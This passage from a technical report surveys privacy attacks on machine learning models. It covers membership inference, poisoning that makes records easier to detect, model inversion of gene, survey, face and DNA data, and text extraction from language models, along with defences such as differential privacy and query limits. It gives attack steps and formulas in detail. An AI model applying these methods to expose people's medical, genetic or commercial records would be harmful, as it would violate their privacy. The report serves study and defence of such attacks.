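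Λ = (probability density of the target's *φ* under the "in" curve) / (density under the "out" curve)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker says "member". A higher threshold gives fewer false accusations.

Suppose a record of an unusual pump fault typically scores 0.99 from models that trained on it and 0.90 from the others. On the new scale, these are about 4.6 and 2.2. If the standard deviation is 0.8 in both groups and the target returns 0.99, Λ is about 90. A record of ordinary running might score 0.995 from models that trained on it and 0.99 from the others. If the target returns 0.99 for this record too, Λ is only about 0.7, which is slight evidence against membership. A loss threshold would treat the two records alike because the target gives them the same score.

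Even a Λ of 90 does not prove membership. If 1% of candidates are members, it raises the odds that the fault record is a member from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of about 48%.

Carlini and colleagues report that LiRA identifies ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. The table shows results that Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) collected in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that 1% of candidates are members.

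| Data | Members caught by LiRA | False-positive rate | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33.2% | 0.1% | 77% |
| Shopping histories | 4.1% | 0.1% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2.2% | 0.001% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 11.2% | 0.001% | 99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.85% | 0.001% | 90% |

On the hospital data, LiRA identified far fewer members than the 95% found in Shokri's test, but most of the records it flagged as members would be members, compared with about 3% in Shokri's test. The two attacks were run on different models, so LiRA may account for only part of this difference.

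LiRA takes a lot of computation because it uses many shadow models, 32 to 256 in the versions that Jebreel and colleagues reviewed. A later attack, RMIA, needs only one to four. It divides the target model's confidence in the candidate record by the average confidence of these models, does the same for many other records from the population, and classifies the candidate as a member if its ratio is higher than most of theirs. The comparison with other records makes up for the small number of models but requires many more queries, so a plant could make RMIA harder by limiting queries.

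Jebreel and colleagues report that RMIA identified 2.1% of members on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on CIFAR-100 with no false positives. They treat such a result as reliable however rare members are, but a measured false-positive rate of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero. A test with 25,000 non-members and no false positives would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.01%. At that rate, if 1% of candidates were members, about a third of the positives on CIFAR-10 could be false.

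### Poisoned records that expose others

As Wang and Luan note, poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference. Florian Tramèr and colleagues described one such attack in 2022. The attacker adds copies of the candidate record with a false label, then checks whether the trained model's prediction has shifted back towards the correct label.

The record of ordinary running in the LiRA example was hard to identify because its score was about 0.99 with or without training on it. An attacker could make it easier to identify by adding four copies labelled "dangerous" to the training set. If the real record is not in the set, a flexible model trains on only the false copies and might give "normal" a score of 0.01. If the real record is in the set, one of the five identical records is labelled "normal", and the score should be close to 0.2. With the same spread as before, a score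 of 0.2 would give a Λ of about 3,000.

The attacker still needs the exact record, a way to add data before training and a way to query the model afterwards. A contractor who supplies maintenance data and uses the finished model could have all three. A plant therefore cannot rely on a leakage test of a model trained on clean data.

### Differential privacy and its bound

Regularisation and hiding the model's confidence scores reduce leakage without guaranteeing any limit, whereas differential privacy guarantees a limit by adding randomness to training. A common method restricts how far each record can move the parameters in a round of training and then adds random noise.

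The definition compares two training sets, *S* and *S′*, that differ in only one record. For every such pair and every set *Y* of possible models,

Pr[training on *S* gives a model in *Y*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *S′* gives a model in *Y*] + δ

A small ε means that no single record can make any outcome much more likely. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and Yeom and colleagues use a stricter version without it.

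To apply this to membership inference, let *S* contain the candidate record and let *S′* have another record in its place. Let *Y* be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members, if δ is negligible. If 1% of candidates are members, at most 2.7% of the records it flags will be members. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the bound is 298%, which places no limit on the attack. A second bound, obtained by swapping members and non-members, limits the true-positive rate to 99.97%, which is hardly more useful.

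Yeom and colleagues prove that the difference between an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates is at most e^ε − 1. At ε = 1 this average-case bound is 1.72, which has no effect because the difference can never exceed 1. The bound at low false-positive rates is still strict at the same ε.

The guarantee holds for any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It also covers the kind of poisoning Tramèr's team described, because the definition applies to every pair of training sets, including those that contain false copies.

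However, differential privacy protects one record at a time. If a plant stores a record every minute, an incident that lasts an hour produces 60 records. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each record weakens to ε = 6 for the whole incident. An attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could then detect the incident's presence in the training data up to 40% of the time.

The added noise also makes a model less accurate, which can be dangerous if the model sets drug doses or detects faults. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, as Gaucher and colleagues prove for the simple task of publishing the averages of *d* measurements over *n* people. When *d* is larger than *n* and the error in each average is well below √*d*/*n* standard deviations, an attacker can identify at least one member with high probability, no matter how the publisher introduced the error. For 100 people and 10,000 genetic markers,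 that limit is one standard deviation. Ordinary averages are about ten times more accurate than that, so rounding them slightly would not protect the members.

The reactor data in INL's backdoor tests had only 27 measurements but over 110,000 records, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. A network trained on such data may still leak information about those records, because it can store much more than 27 averages.

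### Language models and the problem of dates

Membership inference on large language models has become important in copyright disputes, where an author may want to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular text. The attacks are much less effective on these models than on image classifiers. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) write in *G-Drift MIA* that many attacks barely beat guessing when members and non-members come from the same kind of text. They also cite large-scale tests in which even LiRA did poorly on models similar to GPT-2.

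Many earlier successes came from a flaw in the tests. An outsider cannot retrain a commercial model with and without a given text, so researchers typically used older Wikipedia articles as members and articles published after training as non-members. The two groups also differ in topic and style. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a medical study in which the treated and untreated patients differed from the start. A plant could make the same mistake by testing its model with winter records as members and summer records as non-members. An attack could separate them by the temperature of the cooling water, even if the model had memorised nothing.

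Even and colleagues define memorisation as the effect that including a record has on the model, and compare three ways to measure it:

- In a multi-run test, researchers train many models and decide at random whether each one gets the record. This works like a randomised trial but costs too much for large models.
- In a one-run test, they train one model on a random selection of records. This removes the difference in dates, but all the records affect the same model, so the results are not independent.
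- In a zero-run test, they examine a finished model that they had no part in training. Members and non-members may then differ in other ways.

They propose statistical corrections for the tests that need less computation and report that the corrections worked on image and language models. For zero-run tests, the correction relies on finding members and non-members that are otherwise comparable. There may be none if all the members date from before a cutoff, all the non-members date from after it, and the texts' dates can be inferred from their content.

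Ranjan and colleagues claim much better results with a white-box attack. It adjusts the model's parameters slightly to increase the loss on a candidate text, then measures how the model's internal values change. They tested it on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to memorise the members. The members were short questions and answers. Such memorisation favours the attack, although a plant that fine-tunes a model on a small set of its own procedures might create similar conditions.

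The choice of non-members is a bigger problem. Some were questions with a deliberately wrong answer, and others were about events after the model's original training. A language model may be able to tell a true answer from a false one without having seen either during fine-tuning. The attack may therefore have detected what the model had learned before fine-tuning, the kind of confusion Even and colleagues warn about.

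### How serious is the practical threat?

Jebreel and colleagues think researchers have exaggerated the danger. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and data set, and set four conditions for an effective attack. The target model must not overfit by more than 10 percentage points, and its accuracy must be close to the best published result. When 10% of the candidate records are members, at least 95% of those the attack labels as members must be correct. The attack must also require only a practical amount of computation. No attack met all four conditions on any data set.

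Jebreel and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns overfitting. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge, 27 used models that overfitted by more than 10 points. Researchers often train the target on a small part of the available data because they need the rest for shadow models, and this makes the target easier to attack than a model trained on all the data. The paper also cites a re-evaluation in which LiRA's effectiveness collapsed once the target's developers took ordinary steps against overfitting and the evaluators assumed that members were rare.

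But overfitting can be hard to avoid when data is scarce or difficult. The best accuracy they list for the hospital data is 57%. Two of the models they reviewed came within five points of that but overfitted by 29 and 47 points. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (a 2026 paper) argues that models trained on small groups of patients often memorise heavily. A model trained on a plant's records could do the same if the plant has recorded only a few failures.

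The condition on computation is also less convincing for small models. Jebreel and colleagues consider any attack that trains two or more extra models too computationally demanding, since the attacker then does as much work as the developer. This makes sense for a large image network, but in Ozbek's tests on water-treatment data, an autoencoder took only 117 seconds to train. At that speed, 256 shadow models would take a little over eight hours. Collecting suitable data would probably be a greater obstacle than computing time.

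Jebreel and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on the attack. If the training set covers only part of a population, someone outside it may match everything the attacker knows about the target, so the target can plausibly deny being a member. If the set covers everyone, membership is no secret. This is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could use membership to deduce an unknown detail, such as a diagnosis missing from the attacker's copy of a record. The argument is weaker when the attacker has a complete and unusual record and the membership itself is sensitive, as in the HIV example. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership can be sensitive in this way, but consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows so much.

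They conclude that the loss of accuracy from differential privacy is out of proportion to the threat. An organisation can test its own model without settling the general dispute, by running LiRA or RMIA on it before release, and it already has the data an outsider would struggle to collect. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of the model's average loss on test records to its average loss on training records. Developers can calculate this ratio without running an attack, so it is a first check that takes less computation. In the example with scores of 0.99 and 0.90, the ratio is about 10. A low ratio does not show that every record is safe, because an average over thousands of ordinary readings can hide a few memorised records of rare faults.

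## Model inversion: the warfarin-dosing and face-recognition experiments

In model inversion, the attacker has part of a record, or just the name of a class, and uses the model to work out the rest, whereas membership inference starts from a complete record. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) introduced the term in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, where they guessed patients' genes from a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

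### From a patient's dose to a genotype

Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and one patient may need ten times as much as another. Doctors usually start with a fixed dose and adjust it over several weeks of blood tests. Part of the variation in dose comes from two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. An international consortium collected data from 21 sites in nine countries and fitted a linear regression model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs. The model predicts a patient's stable dose from the two genes and details such as age, height, weight, race and other medicines.

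The consortium's data is public and doesn't include patients' names. Fredrikson and colleagues used it as a stand-in for medical data that has to stay private. They trained the model on data from 2,644 patients and kept data from another 853 for validation.

The attacker can query the model and knows the patient's stable dose. The attacker also knows either basic details (such as age, race, height and weight) or everything in the record except the two genes. Two more facts help, and researchers often publish both: how common each value is among the patients, and how large the model's errors usually are. VKORC1 comes in three combinations, and the attack tries each of them:

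1. Fill in the patient's record with each possible genotype, and with every possible value of any other missing entry.
2. Ask the model to predict a dose for each completed record.
3. Weight each record by how common its values are and by how likely the patient's real dose would be, given that prediction.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the largest total.

In symbols, the probability of genotype *g* is proportional to

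Σ *π*(*y*, *f*(*x′*)) × *p*₁(*x′*₁) × *p*₂(*x′*₂) × … × *p_d*(*x′_d*)

The sum covers every completed record *x′* that has genotype *g* and matches what the attacker knows. The model predicts the dose *f*(*x′*) for each record, and *π* is the probability that the true dose is *y* given that prediction. Each *pᵢ* is the share of patients who have the same value as *x′* in entry *i*. Multiplying the shares treats the entries as independent. An attacker who knows only the separate frequencies can assume no less, but the result can be misleading when entries are linked, as ancestry and genotype often are.

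A chemical maker's model could leak a secret in the same way. Suppose it predicts the percentage yield of a batch as

yield = 60 + 8*c* + 0.5*t*

where *t* is the reaction time in minutes and *c* is 1 if the batch used a secret catalyst and 0 if it did not. An outsider knows that one batch ran for 20 minutes and yielded 77%, and believes that 30% of batches use the catalyst. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points.

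| | Without catalyst | With catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Predicted yield | 70 | 78 |
| Distance from the recorded 77 | 7 | 1 |
| Likelihood, e^(−distance²/18) | 0.066 | 0.946 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.046 | 0.284 |

The probability that the batch used the catalyst is 0.284 / (0.284 + 0.046), or about 0.86. This result depends heavily on what else the outsider knows. If the reaction was equally likely to have taken 20 or 30 minutes, the probability falls to about 0.35, because a longer reaction would also explain the high yield. A less accurate model also leaks less. With a standard deviation of 6 points and a known time of 20 minutes, the probability is about 0.45.

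On the real patients, always guessing the most common VKORC1 combination was right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, only about 5 percentage points less than a model trained directly on the patients' data to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model was more accurate than always guessing the most common combination, which about 75% of patients had.

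The attack was about 3 points more accurate on patients in the training set than on the others. A small difference persisted when the researchers repeated the split 100 times, so the model did leak some information about the patients it was trained on. But most of the attack's 22-point improvement over guessing also applied to patients outside the training set.

### Survey answers from published decision trees

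A decision tree sorts records through a series of questions, and each path ends in a prediction. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked trees that users had published on BigML, a commercial machine-learning service. One tree was trained on responses to a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner.

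BigML showed how many training records had followed each path through the decision tree. The attacker found the paths that fit everything known about a person, weighted them by these counts and picked the answer with the greatest total weight.

The steak survey had 332 usable respondents. The published percentages imply that about 57 had admitted cheating and that the attack identified 12 of them with no false positives. The 2014 method, which ignores the counts, also identified 12 but had two false positives.

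In a second survey, with 16,127 usable responses, the attacker tried to work out who had watched pornographic films in the past year. With the counts, the attacker again made no false accusations but found only 0.7% of those who had said yes, or roughly 20 people. Without the counts, about 60% of the accusations were false.

These results are better evidence than the warfarin study that a model can expose its training records. When Fredrikson and colleagues trained new trees on half of the respondents, the attack worked much better on that half than on the rest. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the improvement in precision, with 593 times in one passage and up to 70% in another.

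### Drawing a face by gradient descent

An attacker can try every possible value for a gene with three variants or a yes-or-no answer, but not for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. For faces, Fredrikson and colleagues reversed the training procedure by keeping the model's parameters fixed and adjusting the image.

The attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the model's classes, and starts with a blank image *x*. The cost is

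*c*(*x*) = 1 − (the model's confidence that *x* shows this person)

The attacker calculates how the cost would change with each pixel and moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers it:

new *x* = *x* − *λ*∇*c*(*x*)

Here ∇*c* is the gradient of the cost and *λ* sets the step size. The attack repeats the step up to 5,000 times and stops early if the image no longer improves.

In the pump model from the start of the report, raising the pressure by 1 bar increases *z* by 1.5, while lowering the flow by 1 cubic metre an hour increases it by only 0.1. Gradient descent therefore changes mostly the pressure. If it starts from 8 bar and 25 cubic metres an hour, where the confidence in "dangerous" is 0.5, it reaches a confidence of 0.97 at about 10.3 bar and 24.8 cubic metres an hour. The model gives the same confidence to the real blocked-outlet record of 9.4 bar and 12 cubic metres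 an hour. The attacker has learned that the model treats high pressure as dangerous, but the reconstructed record is not a real one.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested the face attack on 400 black-and-white photographs, ten each of 40 people, and trained on seven of each person's ten.

| Model | Error on new photographs | Time to reconstruct a face |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds |
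| Network with one hidden layer | 4.2% | about 22 minutes |
| Network with two hidden layers | 3.3% | about 12 minutes |

The researchers then showed the reconstructions to paid online workers, who had to pick the same person from five photographs or say that none matched. For softmax regression, the workers were right 75% of the time, and when the person was in one of the five photographs, they picked the right one up to 87% of the time. The most skilled workers came close to 95%. Results for the other two models were worse, but still at least twice as good as guessing.

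Softmax regression, the least accurate model, produced the most recognisable faces. It has one weight per pixel for each person, so its weights already form a rough portrait, and the attack needed fewer than six steps on average to reveal it. Networks with hidden layers spread the same information over many parameters. The workers' task was fairly easy, since a beard or a pair of glasses might be enough to pick one person out of five.

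### Generative priors

For some years this method failed on larger networks, because many images can make a deep network confident and most of them look like noise. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) describes earlier attempts on neural networks, even simple ones, as unconvincing and proposes limiting the attacker's search to realistic images.

The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a face, on public photographs of other people. A second network is trained to distinguish the generated faces from real ones, and training continues until they are hard to distinguish. The attacker then adjusts the list of numbers instead of the pixels to find the face that the target model most confidently assigns to the chosen person. Every candidate looks like a face because the generator can produce little besides faces.

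Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) review this method and nine others in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). One later version, KEDMI, uses the target model to label the public photographs before training the generator, so the generator learns which features that model relies on. KEDMI is also designed to recover the range of images in a class instead of a single face.

Generators have made model inversion practical on networks that companies and armed forces use, but the attacks take time. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for testing image classifiers for military use. On two older graphics processors, one attack took about 12 hours in its fastest configuration and 37 hours in a more demanding one.

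Their pipeline scores a model's risk by how well the reconstructed images reveal its classes and how much they help an attacker train a copy. It rated VGG16, an older type of network, as high-risk, MobileNetV2 as medium-risk and ResNet50 as low-risk. Making 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 did not raise the risk score, which suggests that the extra images repeated much the same information.

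### Attacks that see only the outputs

The face attack uses the gradient, and computing it normally requires the model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the confidence score changes. For softmax regression, Fredrikson and colleagues obtained images that looked identical to those from the white-box attack. For the two larger networks, they estimated that reconstructing a single face would take 50 to 80 days.

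In later attacks, the attacker sends their own images to the target model, collects its confidence scores and trains a second network, called a decoder, to turn the scores back into images. The attacker can then apply the decoder to the scores of an image they have never seen. This approach needs a supply of similar images but not the target's gradients.

Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) used such a decoder on genetic data in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent its input. Research institutions may share embeddings of DNA instead of the sequences themselves to try to protect the people concerned. Kreuer and colleagues trained decoders for three large DNA models on sequences from the public human reference genome, then tried to recover other sequences from their embeddings.

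For two of the models, Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2, the decoder recovered very short sequences almost perfectly. At 100 letters, the similarity to the true sequence fell to 0.67 and 0.68, on a scale where 1 means identical, and for the third model, DNABERT-2, it was 0.51. Kreuer and colleagues claim an advantage over random guessing for DNABERT-2 only on short sequences, so a score of about 0.5 is probably close to chance for long ones.

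Even partial recovery was enough to identify people. The researchers chose 25-letter stretches of DNA where people commonly differ and compared the recovered sequences with those of a group of candidates that included the right person. When the attacker knew where in the genome each stretch came from, 32 stretches were enough to identify 99% of people from Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer embeddings, while DNABERT-2 embeddings required 256. When the attacker had to work out the locations, Evo 2 required 64 stretches and Nucleotide Transformer 128, and the attack on DNABERT-2 never reached 99%.

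This attack recovers data that someone sent through a model, even if the model was not trained on it. An organisation that shares embeddings therefore cannot treat them as anonymous just because its records were not in the training set.

### Recovering text from language models

A language model can write out training text without any search over pixels, but it is hard to tell memorised passages from invented ones. Wang and Luan treat this as a separate attack, training-data extraction, and cite work from 2021 showing that it reduces to membership inference, since the attacker can generate many passages and keep those that look most like members of the training set.

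Membership tests barely beat guessing on many language models, as the previous section explained, but extraction doesn't require them to be as accurate. The attacker needs only a few of the top-ranked passages to be from the training data, not a correct answer for every passage, and can generate more text if the first batch yields nothing.

A recovered passage is stronger evidence of memorisation when its content is hard to guess. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on patients' letters, and the model continues the words "patient number" with a real patient's random ten-digit number. The chance of guessing that number is one in ten billion, so the model must have memorised it. If the model continues "the patient was advised to take" with "warfarin once a day", the sentence may match a real letter, but any model trained on enough medical text could have written it.

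### What counts as reconstruction?

A correct guess about a patient's genes may follow from a general pattern that also holds for people outside the training set, and a realistic face may come more from the attacker's generator than from the target model.

The military study is open to this objection because its main set of test pictures, STL-10, comes from ImageNet, a large public collection, and in several tests the generator had also been trained on ImageNet. The generator could therefore draw a convincing aeroplane before the attack began, and it may have trained on some of the same pictures. The study's four measures do show that an attacker can find out what a model's classes are, which may itself be secret for a classifier of military vehicles. None of them compares a reconstruction with an individual training photograph, so they don't show that an attacker can recover one.

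Kreuer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Most of their sequences from real people were identical to the reference genome, so a decoder that had learned what human DNA usually looks like could score well without recovering anything personal. Their identification test is more convincing because candidates can be told apart only where their DNA differs.

Wen and colleagues define data reconstruction strictly, as recovering a model's whole training set. They note that some researchers claim model inversion yields only one representative example of each class. The warfarin attack does not meet their definition of reconstruction, since the attacker starts with most of the record. A single recognisable face for each person would also fall well short, because the model in the 2015 experiment was trained on seven photographs of each.

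Wen and colleagues propose judging attacks by numerical, consistent and precise measures that also reward diversity. Diversity matters because an attack could return the same average face a hundred times, and each copy might resemble all seven photographs fairly well even though the attacker had recovered none of them. They also use large language models instead of human judges to assess high-quality reconstructions. This makes large tests easier but still does not reveal where an image came from.

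A better check is to compare models trained with and without the record, as in the multi-run tests of membership inference. Wen and colleagues measure memorisation this way, with a definition by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman:

memorisation = Pr[correct answer, trained with the record] − Pr[correct answer, trained without it]

The same subtraction works for inversion. In the warfarin study, the attack was about 22 points better than guessing for patients in the training set and about 19 points better for patients outside it, so only about 3 points can count as leakage of training data. This compares two different groups of patients, whereas Feldman's definition requires retraining the model without each patient in turn.

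Some attacks do recover individual records, usually because the attacker sees more than a finished model's answers. If several organisations train a model together by exchanging gradients, an attacker can adjust a made-up record until it produces the same gradient as a real one. An attacker who can query a model before and after an update can compare the answers to reconstruct the new data. Wen and colleagues also cite a proof that, for one idealised kind of two-class network, the parameters alone contain enough information to recover the training data.

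Which explanation is right makes little difference to the person whose gene or face the attacker has guessed, but the choice of remedy depends heavily on it. Deleting a patient's record and retraining would remove what the model had memorised, but the attacker could still use the general link between dose and gene.

### Rounded scores and query limits

Rounding the confidence scores is a simple defence against the black-box face attack. Changing one pixel barely alters the score, so if the model rounds it, the attacker usually sees no change and cannot estimate the gradient. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, the reconstruction was no longer recognisable, and at 0.1 the attack produced no image at all. They did not test whether an attacker could adapt, for instance by changing many pixels at once. Rounding also gives no protection against an attacker who has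 the model's parameters.

Rounding does little to protect a model that predicts a quantity. If the yield model rounded its predictions to the nearest 5, they would be 70 and 80 instead of 70 and 78, and the probability that the batch used the catalyst would fall only from 0.86 to about 0.80.

Query limits have the same strengths and weaknesses. Estimating the gradient for a face takes about 20,600 queries per step. At 1,000 queries a day, the attack on softmax regression would take almost four months, and the attack on the network with one hidden layer about 175 years. But the warfarin attack needs only three queries to guess VKORC1 if the attacker knows the rest of the record, and the attack on the steak survey needed four per person, so no useful query limit would stop either. An attacker who trains a decoder or extracts a copy of the model needs more queries than these two attacks but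 fewer than the attacks that estimate gradients.

The position of a question in a decision tree affected how well inversion worked. With the cheating question at the top of the steak-survey tree, inversion was only about 1 percentage point more accurate than always guessing "no", and the tree was also most accurate at its intended task. Putting the question near the bottom also weakened the attack. The best position may differ for other data sets.

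### Simulated patients and the cost of privacy

The 2014 study also tested differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient's record can change the model. The main method added random noise to the formula that training minimises. Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 private models at each of five privacy levels, from ε = 0.25 (the strongest) to ε = 100, and attacked each one.

They then estimated how the noise would affect patients. In a simulated clinical trial modelled on a real one, they drew patients from the 853 set aside for validation and followed each for 90 days. One group started on the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, another on a dose from the ordinary genetic model and a third on a dose from a private model. A mathematical model of the body predicted how quickly each patient's blood would clot, and they adjusted the doses at simulated clinic visits from the third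 day on. They then used published statistics to convert the clotting results into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

| Privacy level | Attack on VKORC1 | Risk to patients, compared with the fixed dose |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | About 5 points better than guessing; no advantage on training patients | Higher for stroke, bleeding and death |
| ε = 5 | Clearly better on training patients than on others | Higher for stroke, bleeding and death |
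| ε = 20 | Almost as good as against the ordinary model | Apparently lower for stroke and death; no significant change for bleeding |

Privacy protection strong enough to stop the attack raised the risk of death or other harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed dose. The fixed dose doesn't use or reveal genetic information, so at these settings it would have been both safer for patients and more private than the model.

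A second method did no better at balancing the two aims. It used differential privacy to produce an artificial data set on which anyone could train a dosing model. An attacker working directly from this data set guessed VKORC1 correctly up to about 63% of the time, more often than from the unprotected regression model. Differential privacy limits the influence of each patient's record, but the artificial data still contained the general relationship between gene and dose, in more detail than the regression model did.

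### When the trade-off carries over

These figures depend partly on the methods available in 2014. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) used a simpler method on the same patients, training the model normally and then adding noise to its weights. With moderate noise, the error in the predicted doses stayed satisfactory, and the study proposes this noise level as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and protection for VKORC1. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* presents another method as an improvement on the one Fredrikson and colleagues tested.

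Neither result removes the conflict. The 2022 analysis concerns how well an attacker could distinguish the models that training would produce if one patient had each of the three genotypes. It therefore covers only what the model reveals through that patient's own record, not what follows from the general pattern. A yield model that had learned the catalyst's 8-point effect from thousands of batches, without depending on any one of them, would still give an outsider a probability of 0.86. Preventing that would take enough noise to obscure the 8-point effect, and the model would then predict yields badly.

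The trade-off is therefore likely to carry over to any model in which the secret input strongly affects the output and the attacker knows the true outcome. Better methods of private training can hide what a model has memorised about individual records with less loss of performance, but that memorisation added only about 3 points to the attack's accuracy in the warfarin study, and these methods cannot hide a relationship that the model needs in order to work.

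Whether the lost accuracy endangers anyone depends on how much error the task can tolerate. In the slides for their conference talk, Fredrikson and colleagues write that the failure to balance privacy and accuracy "really matters when inaccuracy is expensive". Warfarin dosing leaves little room for error. According to *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, even ordinary linear models miss the right dose by an average of 10 to 11 mg a week when researchers test them properly. In the simulated trial, the clinic visits did not fully make up for a bad starting dose. A model that forecasts a bearing failure a month ahead could be several days out without harming anyone, while one that controls a process directly might have a margin of only seconds.

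The amount of data also matters, because each record has less influence in a larger training set and takes less noise to hide. A model trained on 100,000 ordinary readings might lose almost no accuracy. But if a dangerous condition appears only once in the data, a strong privacy guarantee prevents the model from learning much from it, because that would reveal that the record was there. This would barely change the average error, so a test of private training has to report errors on dangerous records separately.

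Average error can also be misleading when all the records matter equally. Too high a dose and too low a dose cause different injuries, and one may be easier to correct later than the other. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) therefore kept the simulated health outcomes, along with a measure of the inversion attack's success, when it examined improved private training on the warfarin data. Developers of other safety-critical models would need an equivalent, such as a simulator that shows how often a fault develops into an accident when the noisier model is used.

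They would also need to compare the private model with the alternatives. One is to use no model, as the fixed-dose group did. Another is to keep an accurate model and restrict who can use it, which Fredrikson and colleagues suggest where privacy and accuracy fundamentally conflict. Restricting access is difficult for a hospital network that has to give a dosing model to thousands of doctors, but feasible for a company whose model has a dozen authorised users, provided that the company also controls its contractors' copies.

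## What process monitors and maintenance models leak about a plant

An authorised user of a plant's model, or a contractor with a copy, can learn some of the plant's secrets through ordinary queries. Suppose an outsider can query the pump model from the start of the report and wants to find the pressure at which the plant's operators expect trouble. They keep the flow at 40 cubic metres an hour and try 8 bar, which raises no alarm, then 12 bar, which does, and keep halving the gap. Eight queries locate the limit of 9 bar to within a tenth of a bar.

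Deleting individual records would not hide this limit, because the model needs it to work, just as a warfarin dosing model needs the link between dose and genotype.

### Recipes, fault histories and missing failures

Production recipes can leak in a similar way. In the yield example, an outsider used a model's predictions to work out that a batch had probably contained a secret catalyst. The outsider may also try to infer a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of batches that used the catalyst. Researchers call this property inference. *Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo, 2021) defines it as inferring properties of the training data that seem unrelated to the model's main task. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, 2025) proposes a defence for companies that share models,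 and reports that it stops such attacks more effectively than earlier defences and takes less computation.

Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* covers a report that regards property inference as an auditing tool rather than a privacy attack, because it reveals nothing about specific people. That is reasonable for a collection of photographs, but less reassuring for a chemical maker, whose secrets are mostly facts about the whole data set, such as how often it uses a catalyst or how hard it runs a reactor.

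Fault history is a more natural target for membership inference. Someone with a recording of a compressor failure could test whether a vendor's model was trained on it. But an exact copy of the readings would normally come from inside the plant, and whoever took it would already know about the failure. A positive result is more useful as proof, for example if a plant wants to show that a vendor used its data without permission to train a model for other customers, much as authors try to do with language models.

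A failure that was absent from the detector's training data matters more for safety, because the detector may classify it as normal operation. An attacker with a realistic recording of a failure could test whether it was in the training set, but it is simpler to send the recording to the model and see whether it raises an alarm. The membership result could also mislead the attacker, because a detector may flag a new failure that resembles one in its training data and miss one that was included. A plant can make this probing harder by giving most users a dashboard that shows only live readings, so that they cannot send the model their own records.

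### Maintenance models that several plants train together

Maintenance models are usually trained on time series, and it isn't obvious what counts as one record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) is about inferring whether a whole series, such as a patient's ECG, was in the training data. In a plant, the record could be one minute of readings, a shift or a pump's entire history.

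*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) separates record-level from user-level inference, using brain-activity recordings and electricity-use data. In a plant, the equivalent of a user would be a machine or a site. User-level inference can be much more effective because it combines weak evidence from many records. If each minute of a pump's readings gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of membership, 100 independent minutes give a combined ratio of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. But readings from neighbouring minutes are far from independent. If the 100 minutes contain only as much information as 20 independent ones, the combined ratio is about 7.

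Early stopping limited overfitting in that study's forecasting models. It is a sensible precaution for a plant too, but a small difference on each record could still add up over a machine's history.

Some companies train maintenance models together through federated learning. Each company trains on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a server, which combines them into a shared model. *Machine Learning Model Complexity as a Mitigation Strategy Against Industrial Espionage* (2025), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and Ericsson, considers whether such models expose companies to espionage. The researchers trained models of varying complexity on industrial time series and attacked them with black-box membership inference. They hypothesized that models trained on several features resist the attack better than models trained on one.

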